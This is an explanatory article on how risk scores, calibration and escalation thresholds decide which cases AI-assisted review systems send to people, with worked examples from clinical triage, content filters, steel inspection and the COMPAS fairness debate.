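# Risk scores and escalation thresholds in AI-assisted review

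## What does it mean for a risk score to send a case the wrong way?

A risk score is a number that a computer system gives a case to show how likely or serious a bad outcome is. Hospitals score patients for signs of deterioration, welfare agencies score claims for fraud, and companies that run chatbots score conversations for signs of danger. No organisation can read every record or message with the same care, so the score determines how much attention each case gets. Below some value, the case closes without anyone looking at it. Above that value it goes to a person, and above a higher one it may go to a senior doctor, an investigator or the police. The value at which a case moves to the next stage is the escalation threshold, and the sequence of reviewers and actions beyond it is the escalation path.

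A case goes the wrong way when its path does not fit the facts. Over-escalation sends it to a more intrusive or costly path than it needs, and under-escalation leaves it on a lesser one. Both do harm, as Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) note in *ELICITED* about emergency triage, which sorts arriving patients by urgency. A rating that is too low may delay treatment for a time-sensitive condition, while one that is too high takes staff and treatment space away from other patients.

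### From data to action

In an invented case, a woman writes to her clinic through its messaging app nine days after giving birth. She has had a headache since yesterday and sees bright spots. These can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder that sometimes begins after the birth, so she needs an examination the same day.

The clinic's system uses the text of her message and a few fields of her record as data. A model turns the data into a score of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Software then assigns the severity label "medium", which covers scores from 0.30 to 0.70. Because the score is below the clinic's escalation threshold of 0.70, the message goes to the routine queue instead of the duty nurse. The clinic aims to answer messages in that queue within two days. The reviewer is an assistant with sixty other messages, who can see the label but not the date of the birth.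 The action is a standard reply about rest and fluids.

Any step in this chain can fail, not just the score. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) describes a small pilot in which the step from score to label failed. An automatic judge gave each answer from a public-space assistant a total score and a risk label. The three answers with the lowest scores (15, 17 and 19) were all labelled "excellent", so anyone filtering by label would have missed them.

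In some systems, crossing the threshold triggers the action directly, with no reviewer in between. Google's *Safety settings*, the documentation for the filters on its Gemini models, explains that when a filter blocks a request or a reply, the developer's program receives an error message instead of the content.

### Risk, severity and confidence

Severity is how bad the outcome would be if it happened. Risk combines severity with how likely the outcome is. Confidence is the probability, stated or computed, that the system's answer about the case is right. All three are often numbers between 0 and 1, so they are easy to mistake for one another.

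Google's Gemini API blocks content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader may well find the second sentence more severe. Google Cloud's filters also compute a separate severity score, and its *Safety and content filters* page warns that either score can be high while the other is low. The cloud API uses both scores by default, whereas the web console uses only probability. Content with a low probability and a high severity can therefore pass a filter set up in the console but be blocked by one with the matching setting in code. The page also calls the probability score a "confidence score", so a reader could take 0.1 to mean that the filter is unsure of its verdict, when it means that the content is probably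 harmless.

Computer security has a similar problem with CVSS, a standard for scoring software vulnerabilities. FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that owns the standard, says in a section heading of its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk", and its earlier *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* gave the same warning. A flaw can have a very high base score and still pose little risk on a machine that no attacker can reach.

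Confusing confidence with safety is worse. Suppose the clinic's system classed the woman's message as "harmless" with 95% confidence, and a rule closed every case with confidence above 90%. A 5% chance of error hardly matters for a request to move an appointment, but here it is the chance that she is having an emergency. If one message in a hundred is an emergency, hers is five times as likely to be one as the average message, yet the rule closes it. A sounder rule tests confidence and risk separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026), a theoretical paper that proposes a routing policy, allows automation only if confidence is high enough, risk and impact are each below their own limits, and the sources behind the answer have enough authority.

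Confident errors of this kind turn up in tests. *CURA* (2026), which covers clinical risk prediction, reports a rate of "false reassurance", meaning high-risk patients whom the model classes as safe with low uncertainty. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot 112 written cases and asked for an urgency level and a confidence rating. Of the 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6% were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots gave too low an urgency level, so a rule that sent only the less confident answers to a person would have missed all 23.

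The newest models may do somewhat better. Zhu and colleagues looked at severe errors, in which a model gave one of the two least urgent levels to a patient whom the hospital had recorded in one of the two most urgent. Most models with enough of these errors to compare were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more confident. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in these errors than in their correct answers, so their confidence ratings gave at least some warning.

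### Four outcomes, and the rates built on them

Any threshold sorts cases into four groups. A true positive is a case that needed escalation and was flagged. A false positive is a harmless case that was flagged. A false negative, or miss, is a case that needed escalation but wasn't flagged. A true negative is a harmless case that wasn't flagged.

A set of tornado forecasts from 1884 shows why one needs all four. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather-research body, gives the counts for 2,803 forecasts. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He missed 23 tornadoes and correctly forecast no tornado 2,680 times. Overall, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct, but a critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. When the bad outcome is rare, a system can score high on overall accuracy by never raising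 a flag.

Three other rates are more useful. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the threshold catches, here 28 of 51, or 55%. The miss rate is the remaining 45%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the threshold flags, here 72 of 2,752, or 2.6%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 28%.

PPV also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly positive. Suppose a system scores 10,000 cases using a threshold with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and only the base rate changes.

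| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive cases | 100 | 10 |
| True positives (flagged) | 90 | 9 |
| Misses | 10 | 1 |
| False positives (flagged) | 495 | about 500 |
| True negatives | 9,405 | about 9,490 |
| PPV | about 15% | about 2% |

At a base rate of 1%, reviewers open 585 flagged cases to find 90 real ones. At 0.1% they open almost as many, about 509, to find nine. The system is no worse in the right-hand column; there is simply less to find, and the harmless cases supply false flags at the same 5%. In general:

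PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

If sensitivity stayed the same, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct at the lower base rate.

This is why a PPV from a test set rarely carries over to daily use. *MATRI* (2026) reports a test of a maternal-health assistant on questions built from 150 patient profiles. The system caught 86.7% of the cases that needed escalation (95.6% of immediate emergencies, 77.8% of same-day ones), and 89.7% of its flags were right, which the paper describes as a manageable level of false alarms. These percentages are consistent with 90 cases that needed escalation and 60 that didn't, nine of which were flagged, which would be a false positive rate of 15%. If only 1% of real questions needed escalation, the same rates would give a PPV of about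 5.5%.

A system with a low PPV can still be useful as one tier among several. A review for managers of threat-detection programmes by IDA, the US Institute for Defense Analyses, shows this with an air-cargo screener that often raises false alarms. In our invented example, suppose a second check with the same error rates is applied only to the 585 flagged cases, where the base rate is 15%. It would keep 81 of the 90 real cases and about 25 of the 495 false ones, raising PPV to about 77% but missing nine more real cases. This calculation assumes that the two checks make their errors independently, which is doubtful if both use the same incomplete record.

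Writers use "false-alarm rate" for two quantities. In Finley's table it could mean 2.6%, the share of non-events that drew a warning, or 72%, the share of warnings that were false. *CORRIGENDUM* (2009), a correction in a meteorological journal, reports that 10 of 26 articles used the terms false alarm "rate" and "ratio" inconsistently. *Famous Errors in Statistics* recommends "false alarm rate" for the share of positive classifications that are wrong, while engineers of threat detectors use "probability of false alarm" for the share of harmless items that set off an alarm. Below, "false positive rate" means the share of harmless cases that get a flag, and "the share of flags that are false" means one minus PPV.

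### Five faults and their remedies

A count of misses and false flags shows that cases are going the wrong way, but not why. Any of five faults could have put the woman's message in the routine queue.

| Fault | How it could strand the message | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome predicted | The score estimates how long a reply will take to write, not how ill the sender is | The target of the prediction |
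| Bad ranking | Messages about hay fever score higher than hers | The data or the model |
| Wrong probability | Of messages scored 0.34, 80% turn out to be emergencies | The scale of the score |
| Wrong cut | 0.34 is accurate, but the threshold lets a one-in-three chance of an emergency wait | The threshold |
| Wrong action attached | She gets a flag, and it goes to an inbox that nobody opens before Monday | The escalation path |

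In the best-known example of a wrong outcome, American health systems used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for extra help with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues showed that it predicted health-care costs rather than illness. Less money is spent on Black patients because of unequal access to care, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The programmes also had limited places, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out, so the order of the list determined who got in. A different threshold would only have admitted more or fewer people in order of expected cost. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions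 that the evidence concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre, although the original paper calls the algorithm typical of the industry.

AI review pipelines can have the same fault, but it is harder to see. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses Wi-Fi problems from recorded traffic and sends a case to a person when a composite confidence score is low. The final output was correct in 96% of cases whether or not the component models had agreed, so the score tracked how difficult the recording was but did not reliably predict errors. The paper therefore recommends human review of low-scoring cases to enrich the dataset, not to correct mistakes.

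Discrimination is how well a score ranks true cases above harmless ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case outscores a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Zhu and colleagues had eleven language models assign emergency patients to five urgency levels from simulated triage conversations. Averaged over the levels, AUROC ranged from 0.517 for a small open model to 0.763 for Claude Fable 5. Near the bottom of that range, no threshold can help much, because lowering it catches more emergencies but also flags harmless cases at nearly the same rate. Even the top figure only measures agreement with the urgency level the hospital recorded, which may itself be wrong. A 2023 study of more than five million emergency visits, by Sax and colleagues, classed 32.2% as mistriaged.

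A score can also rank cases well and still give the wrong probability. In a text-classification task, *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) found that reported confidence differed visibly from the actual share of correct answers, yet setting aside a moderate number of the least confident predictions often improved results on the rest. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) compared five models and found that their ranking on choosing the right action differed from their ranking on the quality of their stated probabilities. Calibration corrects the probabilities by rescaling the score to match observed frequencies, which can leave the order of cases unchanged. A clinic that phones its forty highest-scoring patients each day would then still phone the same forty, but one that phones everyone above 20% might phone a very different number.

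In the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the chatbots' thresholds seem to have been in the wrong place. Of 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, and every chatbot leaned that way. This pattern suggests that a system may rank cases tolerably well but set its thresholds too low. Raising the thresholds takes little work and no retraining, but the reduction in overly urgent answers could come with more missed emergencies, beyond the 23 already in the test. Some of the errors are also matters of opinion, since pairs of clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

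Those 23 misses are closer to a wrong action. In every one, the chatbot assigned the level for assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The written reasons often included severe deterioration, or the person no longer being able to keep themselves safe, but the chatbots still chose the less urgent level because there was no active suicidal intent or current violence. Better detection would do little for such a case. The rule that determines the response to each finding needs rewriting.

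It can be hard to tell from the outside which fault caused an error. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a study of OpenAI's consumer health tool by Ramaswamy and colleagues, collected 960 responses to clinician-written cases and found that the tool rated 52% of emergencies too low. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), objects that the tool had to answer with a single letter and could not ask questions. The reply examined open-weight models, whose internals researchers can inspect, and found that features for medical content were active while the model read the case but inactive when it picked the letter. This evidence comes from other models, so it does not establish that ChatGPT Health failed for the same reason. If it did, changing the answer format could help a good deal, while more medical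 training would do little.

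## When does a score mean what it says?

A risk score is calibrated when cases with a given score turn out to be positive as often as the score implies. Of all the messages that the clinic's system scores at 0.34, about 34% should be emergencies. Write f(X) for the score of a case with data X, and let Y be 1 if the case is truly positive and 0 if it isn't. The score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value it takes,

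E[Y | f(X)] = f(X)

The left side is the share of cases with that score that are actually positive. The definition is the same for a confidence value, except that Y is 1 when the system's answer is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

A calibrated score can still be useless. If 10% of messages are emergencies, a system that gives every message a score of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish emergencies from other messages. When calibrated scores are informative, which one is more valuable can depend on the threshold for acting. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) constructs two perfectly calibrated systems for reading medical images, whose probabilities vary around the base rate by the same amount overall.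 One is more valuable when doctors intervene at probabilities of 1/4 or higher, and the other when they intervene at 1/2 or higher, because the systems distribute cases differently around those thresholds.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Few systems give the same score to enough cases to estimate what share are positive, so analysts divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten or fifteen, and calculate the average score and the share of truly positive cases in each. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score. If the score is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Scores are too low where the points fall above the diagonal and too high where they fall below it. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin holds, so a large gap between a point and the diagonal may come from only a few cases.

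Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It averages the gaps between score and outcome, ignoring their direction and weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share positive − average score|

Most cases in a review system are harmless and score low, so they dominate the expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose the clinic's system gives 950 of 1,000 messages an average score of 0.02, and 2% of them are emergencies. The other 50 messages score about 0.60, and 45 of them, or 90%, are emergencies. The ECE is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, which looks excellent, but with a threshold of 0.70, all 45 of those emergencies wait in the routine queue. For uses where the worst case matters, Guo and colleagues also describe maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.30 here.

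*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) points out that small shifts in probabilities near the threshold, such as those caused by noise in a small sample, can flip individual decisions without increasing the overall calibration error.

ECE also depends on the bins. A bin might hold 100 cases scored 0.22, of which 32 are positive, and 100 scored 0.28, of which 18 are positive. The average score is 0.25 and 25% of the cases are positive, so the gap is zero, although both groups are off by ten percentage points. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes this cancelling of opposite errors within a bin. Narrower bins reduce the cancelling, but each holds fewer cases, so its share of positives is noisier. According to Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, the result is very sensitive to such choices. They also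 restate the mathematical result that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the true ECE, however large the sample.

Their alternative sorts the cases by score instead of binning them. It subtracts each score from its outcome (0 or 1), then multiplies the results for each pair of neighbours. If the scores are right, these products average close to zero. If neighbouring scores are wrong in the same direction, the average is positive.

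For escalation, the question is usually whether the scores are right on one side of a threshold. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, argue that a doctor rarely needs to tell a 73% risk from a 74% one, but does need to know whether a patient is above the mark that triggers action. To calculate their cutoff calibration error, one takes every possible range of scores, adds up the outcomes minus the scores within it, and divides by the number of all cases. The error is the largest result. Unlike ECE, it can be estimated reliably from data, but a range with few cases still has little effect on it. In the clinic example, a gap of 0.30 in a range that holds 5% of messages produces an error of only 0.015, the same as the ECE. A clinic should therefore check the gap in the scores around its own threshold, and the number of cases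 there, before it trusts any overall figure.

### How underconfidence filled an inspection queue

A factory example shows how a wrong scale can affect a review queue. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) describes a prototype that inspects photographs of steel surfaces. A neural network assigns each image one of six defect types and a confidence score. If the confidence is below 0.90, or the scores of the two most likely types are less than 0.10 apart, the image goes to a person. Otherwise the software accepts the item, rejects it or sends it for rework, depending on the defect type.

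A low score triggers escalation in this system because the score measures confidence, not risk. Scores that are too low therefore cause over-escalation, whereas in a system that scores risk they would cause under-escalation.

The network classified 268 of 270 test images correctly, but the rule sent 237 of them to human review.

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
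| Below 0.60 | 14 | 50.6% | 12 (85.7%) | Human review |
| 0.60 to below 0.90 | 223 | 79.9% | 223 (100%) | Human review |
| 0.90 or above | 33 | 93.1% | 33 (100%) | Automatic |

The ranking was good, since both errors were in the lowest group. The rule about the two most likely types added nothing to the queue, because all four images it caught also had a confidence below 0.90. However, the scores were underconfident. The 223 images in the middle row had an average confidence of about 80%, but all of them were classified correctly. With the three rows as bins, the ECE is 0.19, and most of it comes from the middle row.

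The software could replace each confidence with the share of correct answers in its row and keep the threshold at 0.90. The middle group would then rise to 100% and pass, while the lowest group, at 85.7%, would still go to review. Inspectors would open 14 images instead of 237 and still see both errors. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 without changing the confidences would send them the same 14 images.

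This calculation is too optimistic because it uses the same images to correct the scale and to judge the result. Even with no errors among 256 automatic decisions, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.4%. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya set the 0.90 threshold by hand as a cautious starting point, without a systematic search, and recommend calibration before any factory use.

The usual complaint about neural networks is that they are overconfident, and in 2017 Guo and colleagues found that this tended to be true of the networks of the day. One image classifier with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.5%. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss, the penalty it is meant to minimise, by raising confidence. Those networks are now old, and the steel example shows underconfidence, so an organisation has to measure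 whether its own system is overconfident or underconfident.

### Three ways to recalibrate a score

Recalibration leaves the model unchanged and adds a step that converts each score into a better probability. The methods below all need a set of cases that have known outcomes and were not used in training. Guo and colleagues also assume that these cases come from the same distribution as the cases the system will score in use.

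Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. The first step is to take the model's raw output z, the number that it turns into a probability. If only the probability p is available, z = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) recovers it. The second step is to choose two numbers, a and b, so that the new probability

q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(az + b))

fits the known outcomes as well as possible. The usual measure of fit is log loss, a penalty that grows steeply when the curve gives a low probability to what actually happened. The last step applies the same a and b to every new case. In the clinic, a score of 0.34 corresponds to z = −0.66. If 80% of the messages with that score are emergencies, and the fit gives a = 1 and b = 2.05, the new value is 1.39, which converts to a probability of 0.80.

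Temperature scaling is even simpler and suits models that choose among several classes. It divides the model's raw output for each class by a single number T, the temperature, before turning the outputs into probabilities. It uses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out cases. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it, so the steel classifier would need a T below 1. Scaling doesn't change which class is most likely, so accuracy stays the same. On the 110-layer network, it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

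Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never falls. It sorts the held-out cases by score and gives each a starting value equal to its outcome, 0 or 1. Wherever a case has a lower value than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging until no value falls. For example, six cases, in order of score, might have outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The third and fourth are out of order, so both become 0.5, and the final values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. A new case gets the value of the step that contains its score.

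This flexibility requires more data. Isotonic regression still left the 110-layer network with an ECE of 5.0% after learning from 5,000 held-out images. Matrix scaling, a far more flexible method, has to fit more than 10,000 numbers when there are 100 classes, and it raised the ECE to 25.5%. With unlimited data, the more flexible method can do better. Rossellini and colleagues show that Platt scaling can stay miscalibrated however much data it has if the true relation doesn't match the shape of its curve, whereas isotonic regression has a guarantee that improves as the sample grows. The guarantee covers the worst case and is very loose. By their formula, it takes about 500,000 cases to ensure, with 95% probability, a cutoff calibration error of at most 0.05.

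Rare outcomes make every method harder to fit. At a base rate of 1%, a set of 1,000 labelled cases contains about ten positives, so the fit at the top of the scale, where the escalation threshold usually lies, depends on very few cases.

### Why recalibration alone changes no route

Call the recalibration g, and suppose it is strictly increasing, so that a higher score always becomes a higher probability. If the clinic recalibrates its scores and also moves its threshold from t to g(t), then

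f(X) ≥ t exactly when g(f(X)) ≥ g(t)

and every case keeps its old route. The Platt curve above turns 0.34 into 0.80 and 0.23 into 0.70. A clinic that recalibrates and escalates from 0.70 therefore sends the nurse exactly the same messages as one that keeps the old scores and escalates from 0.23.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare systems that pass their least certain cases to someone else with an ideal system that hands over all its wrong answers before any right one. Recalibration that rarely changes the order of the cases does little to close the gap, so progress has to come from a score that orders them better. In the experiments of *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), better calibration likewise did not improve the selection of cases to pass on.

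Some recalibrations are not strictly increasing. Isotonic regression creates ties, like the two cases at 0.5 above, which no threshold can separate. Histogram binning also creates ties, because it gives every case in a bin the same value, and it lowered AUROC in the 2024 experiments. Temperature scaling keeps the order of cases by confidence when there are two classes but can change it when there are more. For example, an image with class probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has higher confidence than one with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. At T = 0.5, the first image's confidence rises only to 0.51, because its second class is almost as probable as its first, while the second image's confidence rises to 0.63.

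Recalibrating risk scores can also change which action the software takes, even when the threshold stays the same. *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* (2026) tested this on image generators, where the software uses a risk score to choose whether to allow an output, flag it or intervene. In the most affected group, isotonic recalibration changed the action for up to about 17% of samples. The effect peaked at thresholds between 0.45 and 0.60, where many scores lay close to the threshold. These results don't show whether the new actions were better.

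A well-calibrated score can still have a badly placed threshold. In *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, Musayev (2026) tested whether expected calibration error (ECE) predicts how much a system's F1 improves when its threshold moves away from the default of 0.5. Over 540 runs on 45 tasks, the correlation between ECE and the gain was −0.087, so ECE did not usefully predict the gain. Thirty of the tasks were synthetic, which weakens the result for real data, but there is a good theoretical reason to expect it. F1 combines sensitivity and PPV, and even a perfectly calibrated score reaches its best F1 at a threshold equal to half of that best F1 (*Just Ask Jev*, 2026). That threshold can never be more than 0.5 and is often well below it.

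### When the threshold comes from somewhere else

Miscalibration does harm when people choose a threshold without checking how the scores behave in their own cases. For example, they might base it only on how bad each kind of error is. If the clinic considers a missed emergency nine times as bad as a needless call, it should call whenever the chance of an emergency is at least 10%, because at 10%, nine times the chance of an emergency equals the 90% chance that the call is needless. A score threshold of 0.10 follows this rule only if 10% of messages scored 0.10 are emergencies. If 15% of messages scored 0.05 are emergencies, the clinic leaves them in the queue even though its own stated values call for a call.

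*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) also proves that, when scores are calibrated, the share of positives among unescalated cases never exceeds the threshold. A clinic that accepts emergencies in at most 2% of the messages it leaves in the routine queue could therefore set its threshold at 0.02. This limits the share of emergencies in the queue, not the miss rate. If 10,000 messages were waiting, 2% would still be 200 emergencies. The limit can fail if the scores are too low, so the paper favours testing candidate thresholds on labelled cases, which works without calibrated scores.

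Thresholds also travel. A vendor may set one on data from several hospitals, or an organisation may keep one for years while its cases change. Suppose a score is calibrated at a hospital where 10% of patients have the condition, and a second hospital with a base rate of 1% adopts it. If sick patients look the same in both places, and so do healthy ones, only the odds change:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate)

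At the first hospital, a score of 0.50 means odds of 1:1. The base-rate odds fall from 1:9 there to 1:99 at the second hospital, so the odds for a patient with this score fall to 1:11, a probability of about 8%. To escalate only patients with at least an even chance of having the condition, the second hospital would need a threshold of 0.92 on the old scale. Changing the threshold fully corrects the problem because the patients are still ranked in the same order. Differences in base rates are one reason hospitals with the same sepsis alert may need different thresholds.

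*Just Ask Jev* tested the calibration of a detector of alignment failures, cases where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions. The detector's expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.047 when results from all benchmarks were pooled. Within a single benchmark, the median ECE was 0.168, while a perfectly calibrated detector would have scored about 0.074 by chance. The detector ranked cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.905, but its average probability typically differed from the benchmark's true share of positives by 0.125. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the pooled figure, so a vendor's calibration across all its customers may hide poor calibration at each of them.

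Resetting the threshold with ten labelled examples per benchmark raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793. But on the benchmarks whose labels the researchers had validated, the reset threshold did slightly worse than the default of 0.5. A standard correction that estimates the new base rate from the scores alone also made the results worse. The plain odds formula therefore seems to account for only part of what differs between settings.

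A second test had similar results. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) studied signals inside language models that indicate whether a text contains the answer to a question. The signals ranked cases well within a scenario, but their thresholds did not carry over to new scenarios. However, a common threshold fitted on twelve scenarios and tested on twelve others raised balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of positives and negatives classified correctly) to about 0.9.

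A change in the data themselves is harder to repair. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya added blur, noise and brightness changes to their steel images. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 87.8% at the mildest level and to 38.5% at the next. A threshold of 0.90 protects the factory only if confidence falls along with accuracy, and there is little reason to expect that. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed. Recalibrating on the old, clean images would not help, and if the scores also rank the new images poorly, no threshold will correct the ranking. The factory would need labelled examples of the new images.

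### Groups with different base rates

Groups of people within one system may also share a threshold, and the system can treat them alike on some measures but not on others. If half of the flags are correct in each of two groups (a PPV of 50%) and the threshold misses 40% of the true cases in each, but the groups' base rates are 10% and 20%, then their false positive rates must differ.

| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 10% | Base rate 20% |
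|---|---|---|
| Truly positive cases | 100 | 200 |
| Caught (miss rate 40%) | 60 | 120 |
| False flags (PPV 50%) | 60 | 120 |
| Harmless cases | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |

The group with the higher base rate has more true cases. At a PPV of 50%, there is one false flag for every true case flagged, and in this group the false flags fall on a smaller number of harmless people. A harmless person in this group is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the other group.

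The general formula follows in three steps. With base rate p, the share of all people whom the threshold correctly flags is p × (1 − miss rate). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the share of harmless people, 1 − p, gives the identity in Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

False positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − miss rate)

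If PPV and the miss rate are equal across groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ. Recalibrating the score cannot change this, because the formula follows from counting cases alone and holds for any flag.

Chouldechova applied it to COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and the miss rates were 28% and 48%. The formula gives PPVs of about 62% and 59% for these figures. A high-risk label was therefore right about equally often in both groups, even though their error rates were very different.

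Calibration within each group does not in general imply equal PPVs, though Chouldechova treats it as if it did. PPV is an average over everyone above the threshold, so it depends on how far above the threshold their scores are. If most flagged people in one group score 0.5 and most in another score 0.9, the PPVs will differ even if the score is perfectly calibrated in both groups. The identity is unaffected as long as one assumes equal PPV from the start.

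An agency that wants equal false positive rates can raise the threshold for the group with the higher base rate, but it will then miss more of that group's true cases, and a flagged person's chance of being a true case will usually differ between the groups. Which inequality matters most depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova's argument concerns labels that lead to a stricter penalty, such as higher bail or a longer sentence, which harms people who are wrongly flagged. Elsewhere, a high score leads to an offer of help in avoiding another offence, and the people the threshold misses may have the stronger complaint.

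## Where should the escalation threshold be set?

If a score is a true probability, the best threshold follows from what a review costs and what a missed case costs. Suppose a review costs c, a missed case costs L, and the reviewer recognises a share d of the true cases they see. For a case with probability p of being truly positive, the expected costs are

cost of closing the case = p × L

cost of reviewing it = c + p × (1 − d) × L

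The last term covers the true cases that the reviewer sees but does not recognise. Review is cheaper when

p > c ÷ (L × d)

With c = 50, L = 5,000 and a perfect reviewer (d = 1), the threshold is 1%. At that risk, 100 reviews cost 5,000 and find one true case, which saves 5,000. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of true cases, the threshold rises to 1.25%, because 100 cases must now contain 1.25 true ones for the reviewer to find one. Fewer cases are worth reviewing when the reviewer is worse, and none would be if the reviewer recognised less than 1% of true cases.

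The rule fails if the model's estimate of p is wrong. Suppose the model assigns a risk of 1% to 1,000 cases whose true risk is 5%. With the threshold at 1.25%, the software closes all of them, including 50 true cases, of which the reviewer would have found 40. Reviewing all 1,000 would have cost 50,000 and prevented losses of 200,000. If the model understates every risk by the same factor of five, the software wrongly closes cases with a true risk between 1.25% and 6.25%. Riskier cases are still escalated, and safer ones are not worth reviewing. Recalibrating the model would escalate the wrongly closed cases without any change to the threshold.

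### Reviewers who leave errors behind

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The software has read a field, such as an amount, correctly with probability q. An error costs L and a review costs c, as above, but a reviewed field is still wrong with a fixed probability r. Accepting the field costs (1 − q) × L on average and reviewing it costs c + r × L, so review is cheaper when

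q < 1 − r − c ÷ L

If p = 1 − q is the risk of an error, the condition becomes p > r + c ÷ L. With the same costs and r = 0.25%, the threshold is again 1.25%, but the two rules make different assumptions about what review does.

| Risk before review | Risk after review, if the reviewer catches 80% | Risk after review, if the residual error is 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.25% |
| 1.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
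| 50% | 10% | 0.25% |

Under Lonkar's assumption, reviewing a very safe field increases its risk, which can happen when people retype figures and introduce mistakes. Reviewing a very doubtful field removes nearly all the risk, which is plausible if the reviewer can compare the figure with a clear image of the document. Finding an emergency in a vague message is harder, and a reviewer who misses one in five will miss more where there are more to find. For that task, it is better to assume that reviewers catch a fixed share. Lonkar's paper is theoretical and measures neither the risk left after review nor the share that reviewers catch. Lonkar also notes that a practical model may have to allow for differences in skill between reviewers and for delays in the queue.

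Under either version of the rule, one system may need several thresholds. If a misspelled invoice description costs 100 to correct, a review costing 50 is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 50%, ignoring reviewer error. If an error in the amount payable costs 5,000, the same review is worthwhile when the chance is above 1%.

### When a false flag does harm of its own

So far a review has cost the same whether or not the case was real. Often it doesn't, because a false flag can lead to needless surgery or a visit from an investigator. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give the general formula for a calibrated score, with a separate cost for each of the four outcomes:

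threshold = (C_FP − C_TN) ÷ (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP − C_TN)

FP, TN, FN and TP stand for false positive, true negative, false negative and true positive. Setting C_FP = c, C_TN = 0, C_FN = L and C_TP = c + (1 − d) × L gives c ÷ (L × d) again.

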